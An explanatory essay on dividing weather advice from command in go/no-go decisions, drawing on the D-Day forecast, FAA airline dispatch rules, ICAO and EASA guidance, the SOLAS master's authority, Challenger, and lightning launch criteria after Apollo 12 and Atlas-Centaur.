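# Weather Advice and Command: Dividing Responsibility for Go/No-Go Decisions

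## Who forecasts, who advises and who decides

A go/no-go decision is the choice to start, continue, delay, divert or cancel an operation. Pilots, ship captains and launch directors make these decisions routinely, and weather is often the deciding factor. They usually rely on a weather adviser (a person, a service or, increasingly, a program) for a forecast, a briefing or a recommendation. Law and custom mostly give the final decision to the commander of the craft, meaning the pilot in command of an aircraft or the master (the legal term for captain) of a ship.

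The division between forecasting and deciding was much less clear in its most famous case, the forecast for the Normandy landings of June 1944.

### The forecast for D-Day

Allied planners needed moonlight for the parachute drops and a low tide that would expose the beach obstacles, and in early June only the 5th, 6th and 7th had both. They also wanted what they called "quiet weather", which the National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story* describes as wind of 7 to 10 knots on the coast and 13 to 18 at sea, no more than 30 percent cloud below 8,000 feet, and visibility beyond three miles. Bates (2010), who forecast waves for the invasion, recalls that British climatologists put the chance of a suitable four-day spell in June at 1 in 13.

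Group Captain James Stagg of the Royal Air Force had the job of telling General Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Allied Commander, whether he would get the weather the invasion needed. Stagg drew on three teams of forecasters, from the Met Office at Dunstable, the Admiralty, and an American group codenamed Widewing. On 3 June, two of the teams forecast conditions that would force a postponement, while Widewing was more optimistic, according to *D-Day Analyses* (2014), a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Stagg's American deputy, Donald Yates, persuaded Widewing to agree with the others, and at 9:30 that evening Stagg gave Eisenhower a single forecast for the 5th: complete cloud cover, a cloud base down to 500 feet at times, and winds of up to 30 miles an hour with stronger gusts. Eisenhower postponed the invasion and confirmed the delay before dawn.

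On the evening of 4 June, Stagg presented a different forecast. A cold front was crossing the Channel sooner than the forecasters had expected, and behind it he predicted broken cloud at 2,500 to 3,000 feet and winds of 8 to 18 miles an hour along the French coast. He predicted that this break in the weather would last 36 hours according to Rives's *OK, We'll Go* (2014), or 24 according to Hymel's account for the Warfare History Network. Stagg offers no guarantees in either account. Two days earlier, when Eisenhower pressed him about the 6th and 7th, he had replied that if he answered, "I would be guessing, not behaving as your meteorological advisor". Early on 5 June, Stagg repeated his forecast and left the room, and Eisenhower ordered the landings for the next day.

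The D-Day forecast was good enough, though partly wrong. Ogden (2001) explains in *Meteorological Services Leading to D-Day* that all three teams expected a low near Shetland to move north-east. It went south-east instead, which kept the wind on the beaches higher than they had hoped but held off the next depression for a couple of days. The next suitable tides came around 19 June, and on the 17th the teams agreed on a forecast of calm weather. From the 19th to the 22nd a north-easterly blew at Force 6 or above and wrecked one of the two artificial harbours. The same people, following the same procedure two weeks later, might well have sent the fleet into a storm. One success is weak evidence that a procedure is sound, so D-Day is more useful for showing who did what.

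### Four acts

It is tempting to say that Stagg forecast and Eisenhower decided. At least four different things were going on.

The first was observing and forecasting. More than 500 stations in the United Kingdom sent reports, most of them hourly. One of the important readings came from Ireland, where Maureen Flavin, a 21-year-old at the post office in Blacksod on the west coast, reported falling pressure in the early hours of 3 June. The three teams plotted such readings on charts and used the charts to prepare an outlook.

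Someone then had to explain what the forecast meant for the operation, because a meteorologist cannot tell from a chart what a 500-foot cloud base would do to an invasion. Hymel writes that troop carriers needed a ceiling of at least 2,500 feet, and that bombers needed 11,000 feet for their crews to see the marker flares. On the morning of the 4th, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, the air commander, told the meeting that his bombers could not attack through the cloud Stagg had predicted. Admiral Bertram Ramsay explained the consequences for the ships. According to HistoryNet, Eisenhower had asked the previous evening whether the navy could manage the operation, and Ramsay answered that the assault might get ashore but that worsening weather would rule out an adequate build-up behind it.

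The commanders then made their recommendations, and they disagreed even though they had heard the same forecast. According to Armchair General, on the evening of the 4th Leigh-Mallory called the operation "chancy" and Eisenhower's deputy, Arthur Tedder, agreed. Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the ground forces, said "Go!" They disagreed about how much risk was justified at the forecast wind speed, which none of them disputed, and better meteorology would not have settled the question.

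Finally, Eisenhower polled his service chiefs, but he made the decision himself and did not treat their answers as votes. American Heritage points out that he had secure telephone lines to both Downing Street and Washington but called neither for advice.

In practice, forecasting, advising and deciding overlap. The Met Office's *How our weather advice influenced D-Day and Operation Overlord* describes Stagg as advising that conditions on 6 June would be marginal but sufficient to launch the invasion. Anyone who calls conditions "sufficient" has compared the forecast with the operation's requirements and is already close to making a recommendation. Briefers probably can't avoid this altogether.

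A more serious blurring of advice and command happened before Eisenhower heard anything. On 3 June Tedder asked whether all the forecasting centres agreed, and Stagg said they did. By then they did, but only after an argument in which they had first split two to one. Dunstable reasoned from upper-air charts, while Widewing, the American centre, looked for past weather maps that resembled the present one. Eisenhower had no means of judging between the two methods, so Stagg and his colleagues judged for him. Had Widewing prevailed, Eisenhower would have given the order to sail for the 5th, but Widewing would in effect have made the decision. *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* (Fleming, 2004) concludes that following the American forecast would have ended in disaster.

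### Who knows what

Civilian operations spread the four acts over more people, and each of them holds something the others lack.

| Who | What they do | What they know that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Turns observations and computer models into an outlook | How shaky the outlook is, and where models or colleagues disagree |
| Briefer | Explains the outlook to a particular crew or planning staff | Which parts of it bear on this trip, and what crews forget to ask |
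| Dispatcher | Plans, releases and monitors an airline's flights from the ground, as a certificated employee | The whole route, the fuel plan, the alternative airports, and what other crews have just reported |
| Weather routing service | Forecasts conditions along a ship's planned voyage and recommends a route or speed | The ocean several days ahead, and how the possible tracks compare |
| Pilot in command | Commands the aircraft | The state of the aircraft and crew, and the sky ahead at this moment |
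| Master | Commands the ship | How the ship is loaded, how she is riding, and what the crew can still do |
| Launch director | Runs a rocket's countdown and gives or withholds the final go | The readiness of the rocket, the pad and the launch teams, and the minutes left in the window |
| Operating company | Runs the craft and employs or hires most of the people above | Schedules, contracts, the price of delay, and the record of the whole fleet |

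Stagg belongs in the second row more than the first. Ogden writes that he had done a little forecasting in Iraq before the war and did not consider himself a forecaster. The director of the Met Office picked him because the post called for tact, character and an ability to work under pressure. The job meant getting quarrelling experts to agree on an account and then withstanding questioning by a room of senior officers. Good forecasters may not have that skill, which is separate from reading a chart.

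The RAF also tried to help forecasters and aircrew learn from each other. It issued flying logbooks to forecasters at many stations and encouraged them to fly with the crews. The crews picked up meteorology in the Met Office hut, often the only place on an airfield where all ranks met as equals. Ogden, one of those wartime forecasters, has no doubt that this improved the weather reports crews brought back. At Benson, a photographic reconnaissance base, the RAF usually chose the day's targets itself, but only after a full discussion with the forecasters. The practice survives in the Mobile Met Unit, which the Met Office's *D-Day* describes as forecasters and engineers with military training who travel with the armed forces and advise them on the likely impact of the weather.

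### Why the commander decides, and why that is a worry

The simplest reason to leave the decision with the commander is that the commander knows the craft and crew. A routing service may know the wave height to within half a metre but not that the second engineer is ill or that the deck cargo has started to shift.

Presence at the scene is a weaker reason than it looks, because it helps enormously in judging the current weather but can mislead badly about tomorrow's. On the morning of 4 June, Ramsay observed that the sky was practically clear and the air still, and he wanted to know when Stagg's bad weather would arrive. Welker, Bieli and colleagues (2014), in *The D-Day landing of June 1944*, confirm that the Channel was still fairly calm when Eisenhower postponed. That evening the intelligence chief, Kenneth Strong, looked out at pouring rain and could see no sign of the improvement Stagg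 had just promised, though it did come.

Someone also has to act when conditions change, and a committee is slow. On the evening of 4 June, Ramsay said he needed to issue a provisional warning within half an hour if the invasion was to go ahead on Tuesday. Late changes are also harder to carry out when the commander is not aboard to order them directly. When Eisenhower postponed, the order did not reach a convoy of 138 ships bound for Utah Beach. Two destroyers searched for the convoy without finding it, and a seaplane finally dropped the message in a canister onto the deck of the lead ship.

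The strongest reason for the commander, rather than the forecaster, to decide is that weather is only one of the risks. Waiting for the next suitable tides would have endangered secrecy, worn down men already packed into ships, given the Germans two more weeks to strengthen the beaches, and tried Stalin's patience. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and SHAEF Commanders Review D-Day Weather, Bombing Plans, and Civilian Warnings* summarises the minutes of the commanders' meeting on 2 June, which covered the weather forecast, the bombing of French towns, and how to warn civilians without revealing the invasion. Stagg had neither the information nor the standing to weigh these concerns against the weather. An adviser who answers only for the weather also has a reason to lean towards pessimism, since predicting a storm that doesn't arrive usually does a forecaster less harm than failing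 to predict one that does.

However, commanders get tired. Eisenhower rose at 3:30 on the morning of the final decision, and he dated a note he wrote that day July instead of June. Witnesses later disagreed about whether he had sat or paced, and whether he took under a minute or a full five to decide. Rives attributes some of that confusion to stress. Eisenhower's adviser, Stagg, was in no better shape, and wrote in his diary, "I am now getting rather stunned, it is all a nightmare". Exhaustion is a reason to give the decision to someone else only if that person is rested. A dispatcher who has just come on shift may be, and so may the staff of a routing service ashore when a ship's master has been on the bridge all night.

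Commanders are also under pressure to go, which affects how they listen to advice. On 3 June Eisenhower asked Stagg whether he might be a little more optimistic the next day. Tedder asked whether the centres agreed, and Hymel thinks he was hoping that one of them did not. Before the next briefing Ramsay gave Eisenhower the naval forecasters' latest view, which Stagg did not know. It matched Stagg's own, so it did no harm. If it had been more optimistic, it would have been hard to tell whether the commanders wanted a second opinion or just a more favourable one.

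Whoever makes the decision also needs some skill at reading forecasts. Eisenhower's headquarters had a sensible test for this. His chief of staff had Stagg produce a practice forecast every Monday for an imaginary D-Day on Thursday, then compared it with the actual weather. This gave Eisenhower some idea of how far to trust Stagg without having to learn meteorology. He needed that check because forecasters could be confident without being accurate. Irving Krick at Widewing believed his method worked up to five days ahead. But when one of Stagg's deputies checked the headquarters' experimental five-day forecasts, he found that repeating the day-two forecast for days three, four and five would have done as well or better. Most masters and pilots get no such trial period, and many never meet the forecaster they rely on.

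These objections weaken the case for the commander's authority when the decision depends on a single judgement that the adviser has made and the commander cannot check. The case remains strong when several risks compete and only the commander can see them all. None of the objections shows that the forecaster should decide instead.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability mean different things, though people use the words interchangeably. Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision. Liability means being legally subject to payment or punishment for a decision or its consequences.

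Flavin was responsible for reading a barometer correctly, and Stagg for the forecast. Stagg was also accountable for the forecast. At about nine on the morning of 5 June, he telephoned Eisenhower's operations chief to explain why the postponement had been right, since some of the service chiefs apparently doubted it. Eisenhower was accountable for the order to go. Liability was hardly a concern for any of them, but it matters a great deal in commercial shipping and aviation, where it can fall on a company that neither made the forecast nor decided to sail or fly.

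Blame does not reliably follow any of these definitions. Before the invasion General Freddie Morgan, its lead planner, wished Stagg luck and reminded him that "we'll string you up from the nearest lamp post" if he misread the omens. Morgan was joking, but his joke put the blame on the adviser. Eisenhower accepted it himself in a misdated note he meant to use if the landings failed: "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone." He also wrote that he had acted on the best information available.

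Eisenhower's note was generous, and it was fair to an adviser who had done his job honestly. But if Stagg had passed on Widewing's forecast without testing it, Eisenhower would have been accepting blame for a failure in a task that was never his, and the people who had failed might not have had to explain why.

A weather adviser who describes the service as "advice only" may be describing a real division of work or merely shifting the blame to whoever decides. The phrase would have been accurate on the evening of 4 June 1944. Eisenhower had service chiefs to tell him what the forecast meant, several weeks' experience of how Stagg's forecasts turned out, other risks to set against the weather, and the freedom to wait. A ship's master alone on the bridge at night also has the last word, but he has a recommended route he cannot check and an owner who wants the ship in port by Thursday.

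## Assigning the right to say go and the right to say no

Having the final say over a flight can mean holding different powers. One captain may be free to refuse a flight but unable to take off if someone on the ground refuses it. Another may be free to do either but unable to get a new forecast at three in the morning. Regulations and company manuals are therefore better if they separately assign the power to start, the power to stop, and the power to demand more information before doing either.

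The drafter has to specify who holds each power, whether that person can use it alone, when it begins and ends, and what happens if somebody doesn't answer. A rule such as "The captain has final authority" specifies only who holds the power.

The Normandy landings are easy to describe this way. Eisenhower held all three powers and could use each alone, while Stagg held none. If Stagg had thought the crossing hopeless and Eisenhower had disagreed, Stagg could only have repeated his forecast.

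Civil operations more often give somebody a veto, the power to stop an operation but not to order it to start. A person with only a veto cannot send anyone into a storm, though unnecessary stops can waste a great deal of money. In rocketry, a written weather limit can stop a countdown even if the launch director wants to continue. People drafting the rules are more likely to forget the power to demand information. That power is of little use unless somebody else has a duty to answer and the craft stays where it is until the answer comes.

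### The private pilot

American private flying has the simplest arrangement. Under *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in the same part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks.

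So the pilot can start or stop the flight without anyone else's agreement. A weather briefer can advise strongly against the flight but cannot prevent it. The pilot can ask for any information he wants, but section 91.3 does not require anyone to supply it.

Letting the pilot alone make the go/no-go decision has considerable advantages. On most private flights, nobody else knows the condition of the aeroplane or how well the pilot slept, and nobody else is around to consult. After an accident, it is clear whose decision it was. The drawback is that the pilot judging the weather also wants to get home, and no second person has to agree. That may be tolerable when the few people aboard know the pilot and chose to come, but less so on an airline flight, which has many more passengers, who have usually never met the captain.

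### Two signatures for an airline flight

US rules sort airline flying into "domestic" operations, "flag" operations (scheduled international flights) and "supplemental" operations (mostly charter and cargo). The rule for domestic flights, section 121.533 in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, has five clauses. It dates from 1964, was last amended in 1996, and was still in force in July 2026.

Clause (a) makes the airline responsible for operational control, the authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. Named people have to exercise that authority on the airline's behalf.

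Clause (b) makes the pilot in command and the dispatcher jointly responsible for preflight planning, delay, and the dispatch release, a document that sets out the terms on which the flight may go.

Under clause (c), the dispatcher alone is responsible for monitoring the flight, issuing the information its safety requires, and cancelling or re-planning it if "in his opinion or the opinion of the pilot in command" it cannot operate safely. Because either opinion is enough, a dispatcher who thinks the weather is fine must still act on the captain's doubts.

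Clause (d) puts the pilot in command of the aircraft and crew during flight time, and responsible for everyone and everything aboard. Clause (e) adds full authority "without limitation" over the other crew members. That authority does not cover the dispatcher, who is not a crew member.

The flag rule, section 121.535, is nearly identical. One difference is that the flag dispatcher issues "instructions and information", while the domestic dispatcher issues only information. The word "instructions" might matter if a dispatcher and a captain disagreed during a flight over the Atlantic, although the FAA's lawyers tend to discuss the two sections together.

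Both the pilot and the dispatcher must agree to start a scheduled flight. eCFR's *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* forbids anyone to start one unless a dispatcher specifically authorises it, with an exception for domestic flights that stop for no more than an hour at an intermediate airport named in the release. Under eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*, the pilot and the dispatcher may sign the release only if they both believe that the flight is safe, so a captain who has doubts but signs because the dispatcher sounds confident breaks the rule.

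The wording requires the agreement of "an" aircraft dispatcher, so an airline could presumably look for a more willing dispatcher, or a more willing captain, but it cannot start the flight without the agreement of both. The airline can also veto a flight itself, and under section 121.551 it must restrict or suspend operations when it knows of hazardous conditions, at an airport for instance, until they are corrected.

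Under section 121.599, a dispatcher may not release a flight without being "thoroughly familiar" with the reported and forecast weather along the route. Under section 121.601, the dispatcher must then give the pilot, without being asked, all available reports and forecasts of weather that may affect safety, including thunderstorms, clear-air turbulence and low-altitude wind shear, and must keep doing so during the flight.

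Dispatchers must give pilots forecasts "before beginning a flight." For this purpose, the FAA's lawyers wrote, a flight begins when the aircraft pushes back or taxis from the gate. Their memorandum, *Request for Legal Interpretation of 14 C.F.R. § 121.601*, answered questions sent in February 2014. It rejected one airline's argument that a flight begins when the captain signs the release, which would have ended the duty at the signature. Hours can pass between signature and departure, and the weather can change in that time. The dispatcher must keep updating the pilot both before and after the aircraft leaves the gate.

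The release also has limits. If a crew still on the ground receives a new route from air traffic control by data link, the captain may not accept it until the dispatcher agrees, unless the two had already considered that route in their planning and found it safe (FAA, 2015).

The airline rules seem to conflict with the "final authority" that section 91.3 gives the pilot. When asked which applies, the FAA (2010) replied that the specific airline rules apply in place of the general one. An airline captain therefore cannot use section 91.3 to leave the gate over a dispatcher's objection. In flight, the pilot keeps the ultimate authority to decide that an action is necessary even if it breaks a rule, and a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the pilot's judgement.

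The table puts these rules together for a scheduled flight.

| Situation | Pilot | Dispatcher | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before departure | Yes | Yes | Both sign, and the flight may go if it meets the other rules and the airline has not suspended operations |
| Before departure | Yes | No | The flight does not go, because it has no authorisation |
| Before departure | No | Yes | The flight does not go as planned; the dispatcher must cancel or re-plan it |
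| Before departure | No | No | The flight does not go as planned |
| Weather worsens after take-off | Unsafe to continue | Safe | The pilot must stop heading for that airport, unless the pilot sees no safer course |
| Weather worsens after take-off | Safe | Unsafe to continue | The same: the pilot must stop heading for that airport, unless the pilot sees no safer course |
| Weather worsens after take-off in a way that needs immediate action | Out of contact | Sees an emergency | The dispatcher declares an emergency and takes whatever action he thinks necessary |

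The dispatcher's objection alone can still stop a flight from continuing after take-off, which makes that row the surprising one. Under section 121.627, a pilot may not let a flight continue towards its airport if either the pilot or the dispatcher thinks it cannot be completed safely. The pilot can override the dispatcher only by concluding that no safer procedure exists, and continuing then counts as an emergency. The pilot must keep controllers and dispatch informed, and must report any deviation from the rules in writing within ten days of returning to base. Section 121.629 has a similar rule for icing, under which either person's opinion is enough to prevent releasing a flight, continuing it or landing.

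So the dispatcher's right to say no is absolute on the ground. It continues after take-off, but the pilot can then overrule the dispatcher, though only for a stated reason and with some paperwork afterwards. That seems about right, because an aeroplane at the gate can wait while the two settle a disagreement, whereas one in the air is burning fuel, and turning back may be the more dangerous choice.

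The arrangement benefits from the knowledge of both people, and one may be rested when the other is not. It costs money because somebody has to staff the desk day and night, and sometimes it will mean cancelling a flight that would have arrived without trouble.

### Charter flights

At charter and cargo operators, different people hold the same three powers. Under section 121.537, the pilot in command and the airline's director of operations share responsibility for starting, continuing, diverting and ending a flight, a broader shared responsibility than on scheduled flights. The director may delegate these functions, typically to an employee called a flight follower, but not the responsibility for them. The operator's manual must list everyone who may exercise operational control.

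A charter captain needs someone else's agreement to depart. FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), an advisory circular for airlines and inspectors, states that captains cannot authorise their own release. The captain may sign it only when both the captain and the authorised person on the ground believe the flight is safe.

The duty to be thoroughly familiar with the weather, however, shifts from the dispatcher on a scheduled flight to the pilot on a charter. Section 121.601 requires the dispatcher to give the airline captain reports on airport conditions before departure and further weather information in flight. On a charter, section 121.603 requires the captain to obtain this information, even though the circular describes the director or flight follower as routinely supplying it.

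The ground's power to stop a charter flight in the air is also less clear. The director must cancel, divert or delay a flight if either the director or the pilot thinks it unsafe. But the ban on continuing against a dispatcher's opinion applies to "domestic and flag operations only". The rules therefore require the director to divert a charter flight the director thinks unsafe, but don't require a captain who disagrees to turn.

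The difference probably exists because charter operators fly irregular trips to unfamiliar places, and many are too small to keep a full dispatch office. These reasons don't make it any safer, since a crew flying somewhere for the first time probably needs a well-informed second opinion more than a crew on a regular route does.

### Where the dispatcher only assists

Outside the United States, the person on the ground can have much less power. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets the minimum standards for international commercial flights in *Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022). These standards make the airline responsible for operational control and allow it to delegate that responsibility only to the pilot in command and, if the airline's approved method of supervision requires one, to a dispatcher. An airline whose approved method requires no dispatcher can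 delegate operational control to the pilot alone.

ICAO defines a dispatcher, where there is one, as someone who "supports, briefs and/or assists" the pilot. The listed duties are to help prepare the flight, help draw up and file the flight plan, pass on safety information during the flight, and raise the alarm if nobody can find or contact the aircraft. The list includes nothing like the American duty to cancel, or the American requirement that two people believe the flight is safe. ICAO's dispatcher must inform the pilot but cannot veto the flight unless national law or the airline grants that power.

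European law requires each airline to set up a system for exercising operational control. *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2022), the official guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), states that this does not mean airlines must have licensed dispatchers. If an airline uses dispatchers, it should train them to ICAO's standards, and they should be briefed before each shift on the weather and the flights already in the air. Britain kept this approach after leaving the EU. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 ORO.GEN.110(c) Operator responsibilities*, with wording in force since October 2025, also requires no licensed dispatcher.

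European operators set out who decides in their own manuals. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.110(c) Operator responsibilities*, each operations manual should describe who is responsible for starting, continuing, ending or diverting each flight. US federal regulations contain most of the table above, while a European airline draws up its own. One airline may therefore give its dispatchers a real veto and another may treat them as clerks. This approach suits an operator with four aeroplanes, but the quality of the arrangement depends heavily on who wrote the manual.

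Dispatchers dislike giving operational control to the pilot alone. *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025), which their international federation, IFALDA, submitted to ICAO's assembly, argues that this creates a potential single point of failure. A pilot in flight depends on a radio or data link for every update, while a dispatcher has continuous access to all the information on the ground. The paper describes the shared American and Canadian model as highly effective at managing risk.

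The argument is stronger for the hours before departure than for the case IFALDA stresses. If the link fails, a dispatcher cannot pass on even perfect information, and the pilot decides alone under any rule. Before departure the link hardly matters, and a second person with a duty to study the route can catch something the crew missed. IFALDA is also an interested party, and its paper does not compare accident rates in Europe and North America, which would be the most useful evidence. The case for the American rule rests mainly on fairly persuasive reasoning rather than on a measured difference in safety.

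### The ship's master

A ship needs no second signature. The master decides, and international law concentrates on stopping other people from interfering.

The main rule is regulation 34-1 in Chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). It forbids the owner, the charterer, the company operating the ship "or any other person" from preventing or restricting the master from taking or carrying out a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. "Any other person" is broad enough to include a weather routing service or a port agent. SOLAS is a treaty between states, so the prohibition binds an owner through the law of the country whose flag the ship flies. Chapter V covers all ships on all voyages, except warships and a few others.

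The test has two parts. First, the decision must rest on the master's professional judgement, so the owner's disagreement does not matter, though a tribunal could probably still ask whether a competent master might have reached the same view. Second, the decision must be *necessary* for safety. The rule protects a master who shelters behind an island because he believes the hatch covers will not survive the seas outside, but not one who takes a longer route because it is more comfortable. Charter disputes often depend on which of these a master was doing.

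Although regulation 34-1 covers "any decision", in practice it mostly protects the master's power to stop, because safety often requires a ship to slow down, turn back or stay in port but seldom requires her to set out. One exception is a ship that leaves harbour ahead of a hurricane because she would be safer at sea. An owner can therefore usually order a ship to stay in port without breaking the regulation, but breaks it by forcing her to leave against the master's safety judgement.

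The International Safety Management (ISM) Code addresses the same problem through the company's internal rules. Another chapter of SOLAS makes the Code compulsory for passenger ships and for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on international voyages. The company must have a written safety management system, which must state clearly that the master has "overriding authority" and responsibility for decisions about safety and pollution, and that the master can request the company's assistance as necessary.

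That last provision is close to the power to demand information, and the American rule for private pilots has no equivalent. A master who is unsure of a recommended route can cite the company's manual when asking for help. The Code does not specify how quickly the company must reply or what the reply must contain. A thorough manual would, for example, name the person who answers at night and state that the ship may slow down or wait in the meantime.

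The case for the master's authority is stronger at sea than it would be in an airline. A flight has one obvious moment at which two people can sign, and the forecast already covers most of the weather that matters. An ocean voyage may last three weeks, well beyond the range of any useful forecast, so the decision to leave port settles much less than the dozens of decisions that follow. Help may be days away. The drafters had in mind a master on board, so their wording will be hard to apply to ships commanded from an office ashore.

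Neither rule gives anyone a duty to say no to the master. SOLAS protects a cautious master from a reckless owner, but it does not stop a reckless master whose owner is content to let him go. A dispatcher's veto would be useful in that case. The rules also do not help a master who would have refused to go had he known that the forecast had changed.

### If two people are responsible, is anyone?

The obvious objection to the airline model is that when two people share responsibility, neither takes it. The captain assumes that the dispatcher has checked the weather properly, the dispatcher assumes that the captain would object if anything looked wrong, and both sign.

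The FAA's circular takes the opposite view. It describes operational control as "minimizing decision errors by imposing joint responsibility", with close coordination between pilot and dispatcher. A calculation shows why that might work. Suppose that each of them, judging alone, would wrongly accept one unsafe flight in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. Both will then accept only one unsafe flight in a hundred. The drawback is that if each also wrongly refuses one safe flight in ten, the pair will refuse 19 safe flights in a hundred.

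The real figures are surely different, and the assumption of independence is the weak point. Pilot and dispatcher usually read the same forecast, so if it is wrong, both will be wrong, much as all three of Stagg's teams misjudged the same low near Shetland. Their mistakes are independent only to the extent that each has information the other lacks, such as the captain's view of the aircraft or the dispatcher's reports from other crews. A dispatcher who approves whatever the computer proposes adds no independent check. IFALDA reports that in some countries individual dispatchers oversee hundreds of flights a day. At that rate the objection is correct, because nobody can form a belief about the safety of each flight.

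A dispute over a Delta shuttle flight from Washington to New York in November 2004 shows how sharing responsibility can go wrong on a smaller scale. It concerned fuel, but weather could have produced the same sequence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals as well as investigating accidents, described the events in its *Opinion and Order* (2008). Before take-off, air traffic control gave the crew a new route 97 nautical miles longer than planned. The crew accepted it, sent the dispatcher a message with the new route and their fuel, 10,500 pounds, and took off. The dispatcher calculated that the fuel fell short of Delta's standards and told them to refuse the route, but his message reached them shortly after take-off.

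The captain testified that he would not have accepted the take-off clearance if the message had come in time. Once airborne, the crew obtained a shortcut and a higher cruising altitude, and the dispatcher agreed that they now had enough fuel. Near New York they declared a fuel emergency to avoid a detour and landed with more than the required reserve.

The FAA tried to suspend the captain's certificate for 120 days and the first officer's for 45. Delta sided with the pilots, arguing that they could use contingency fuel for the longer route, even though its own dispatcher had told them to refuse that route. The Board ruled for the pilots because the FAA had not proved that the fuel regulation required the extra amount.

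Two pilots, a dispatcher and an airline were all responsible, and nobody was penalized because the case collapsed over what the fuel rule meant. The Board did not excuse the pilots on the ground that a dispatcher shared the job, so the outcome does little to support the objection. The dispatcher, acting as the second check, found the problem, but the check failed because the crew had asked a question and nothing held the aeroplane on the ground until the answer arrived. The FAA's 2015 letter is clear that a crew in that position must first have the dispatcher's agreement, unless the two had settled on the route in advance.

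The objection is strongest when responsibility is shared vaguely, with nothing in the manual beyond "safety is everyone's responsibility." Under section 121.533, the pilot and dispatcher are jointly responsible only for planning, delay and release, while the dispatcher monitors the flight and the pilot commands it. Each must personally believe the flight can be made safely before signing the release, so "I relied on the dispatcher" is a poor excuse for a captain who had doubts. The airline can't escape responsibility by blaming either of them, because air carriers answer for violations their employees commit in the course of their work, according to the FAA's memorandum on section 121.601.

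The rules are most specific about emergencies, when confusion would be most dangerous. A dispatcher who learns of an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action must tell the pilot, find out what the pilot has decided, and have that decision recorded.

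## Setting weather limits in advance and acting on a probability

The power to stop an operation is hard to use if nobody has agreed on a wind limit, because whoever holds that power has to win an argument on the day, usually with someone senior who wants to go ahead. An operating limit is a value, such as a wind speed or wave height, beyond which the operation must stop or someone must review it. If the operator sets the limit months ahead, most of the argument happens then.

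Any limit is a compromise between cancelled trips and accidents. People who set a 30-knot limit in January don't know which trip it will cancel in October, so they have little reason to set it too high. On the day, with passengers waiting on the quay, everybody has a reason to raise it. A number also lets a deputy, an inspector or a court compare a recorded gust with the limit, but they can check very little against a manual that leaves heavy weather to the master's judgement. Some operators have had no numerical limit, as was the case for the motion of the cruise ship Spirit of Discovery.

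The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows the danger of negotiating a limit at the last minute. According to The Space Review's *Weather and launch failures*, the shuttle had no temperature limit for launch. Most American rockets descended from missiles that had to work at 65 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, and Florida is rarely cold. Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, had seen joints leak on earlier flights, apparently more in cold weather, and recommended a minimum of 53°F. NASA objected, Thiokol withdrew the recommendation, and Challenger lifted off with the air in the upper 20s. All seven crew members died. Thiokol had to justify a new restriction to a customer with a launch schedule to meet, whereas NASA would have had to justify a waiver if 53°F had already been in the launch rules.

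NASA's *Space Shuttle Weather Launch Commit Criteria*, from later in the programme, gives a table of minimum temperatures, from 36 to 48°F depending on wind and humidity.

### Rockets that make their own lightning

Launch commit criteria are the written weather and technical conditions required for a rocket launch. At Cape Canaveral, the most elaborate criteria concern lightning, and they exist because of two launches that went wrong.

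Before November 1969 the Cape's lightning rule amounted to keeping rockets out of thunderstorms, and Apollo 12 complied with it. Half an hour before launch there was light rain, broken cloud at 240 metres and a peak wind of 14 knots, all within limits, according to the NASA history *Moonport*. The launch operations director, Kapryan, was worried about lightning and considered a hold, but an Air Force aircraft reported no lightning within 32 kilometres. A liquid oxygen pump had also failed, leaving only the backup, so he had to launch then or scrub, and he chose to launch.

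Lightning struck the Apollo 12 rocket 36.5 seconds after lift-off and again at 52 seconds. *Analysis of Apollo 12 Lightning Incident* (Godfrey, Mathews and McDivitt, 1970) reports that the fuel cells disconnected, the guidance platform tumbled, and nine sensors failed permanently. The crew restored power and went on to the Moon. There was no other sign of lightning in the six hours before the launch or the six hours after it. The rocket had set off the lightning itself, a possibility that nobody at NASA had considered.

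Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, explain how a rocket triggers lightning. The rocket and its hot exhaust plume together form a very long electrical conductor. When they rise through a cloud that already holds some charge, they concentrate the electric field around them until the air breaks down and lightning passes through it. This can happen in a field a hundred times weaker than natural lightning needs, so a layer of cloud that would never produce lightning on its own can be dangerous. The launch records fit this explanation. Vandenberg, in California, has very few thunderstorms, yet before 1998 the lightning rules scrubbed 5.4 percent of launches there, compared with 4.7 percent at the Cape.

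After Apollo 12, NASA tightened its weather rules but accepted a small remaining risk. Rockets had to stay at least 8 kilometres from thunderstorms, out of the clouds along cold fronts, and out of cumulus clouds with tops above about 3,000 metres. NASA also calculated how the rules would affect delays, and it could weigh the results calmly because no rocket was waiting on the pad. The chance of a weather delay rose from 10 to 18 percent on a February afternoon and from 3 to 18 percent in summer.

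The second launch was on 26 March 1987, when an uncrewed Atlas-Centaur carrying a Navy communications satellite took off into heavy rain. About 48 seconds later it triggered a lightning flash to the ground. *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* (Christian, Mazur and colleagues, 1989) attributes the loss to a stray signal that the current sent into the guidance computer's wiring. The rocket swerved and broke up. The Los Angeles Times' *Rocket May Have Sustained 9 Lightning Strikes* put the cost at $78 million for the rocket and $83 million for the satellite, and reported that instruments near the pad read as low as minus 7,360 volts per meter at the time. A reading of minus 1,000 would have stopped a shuttle launch, but NASA applied that limit only to shuttles.

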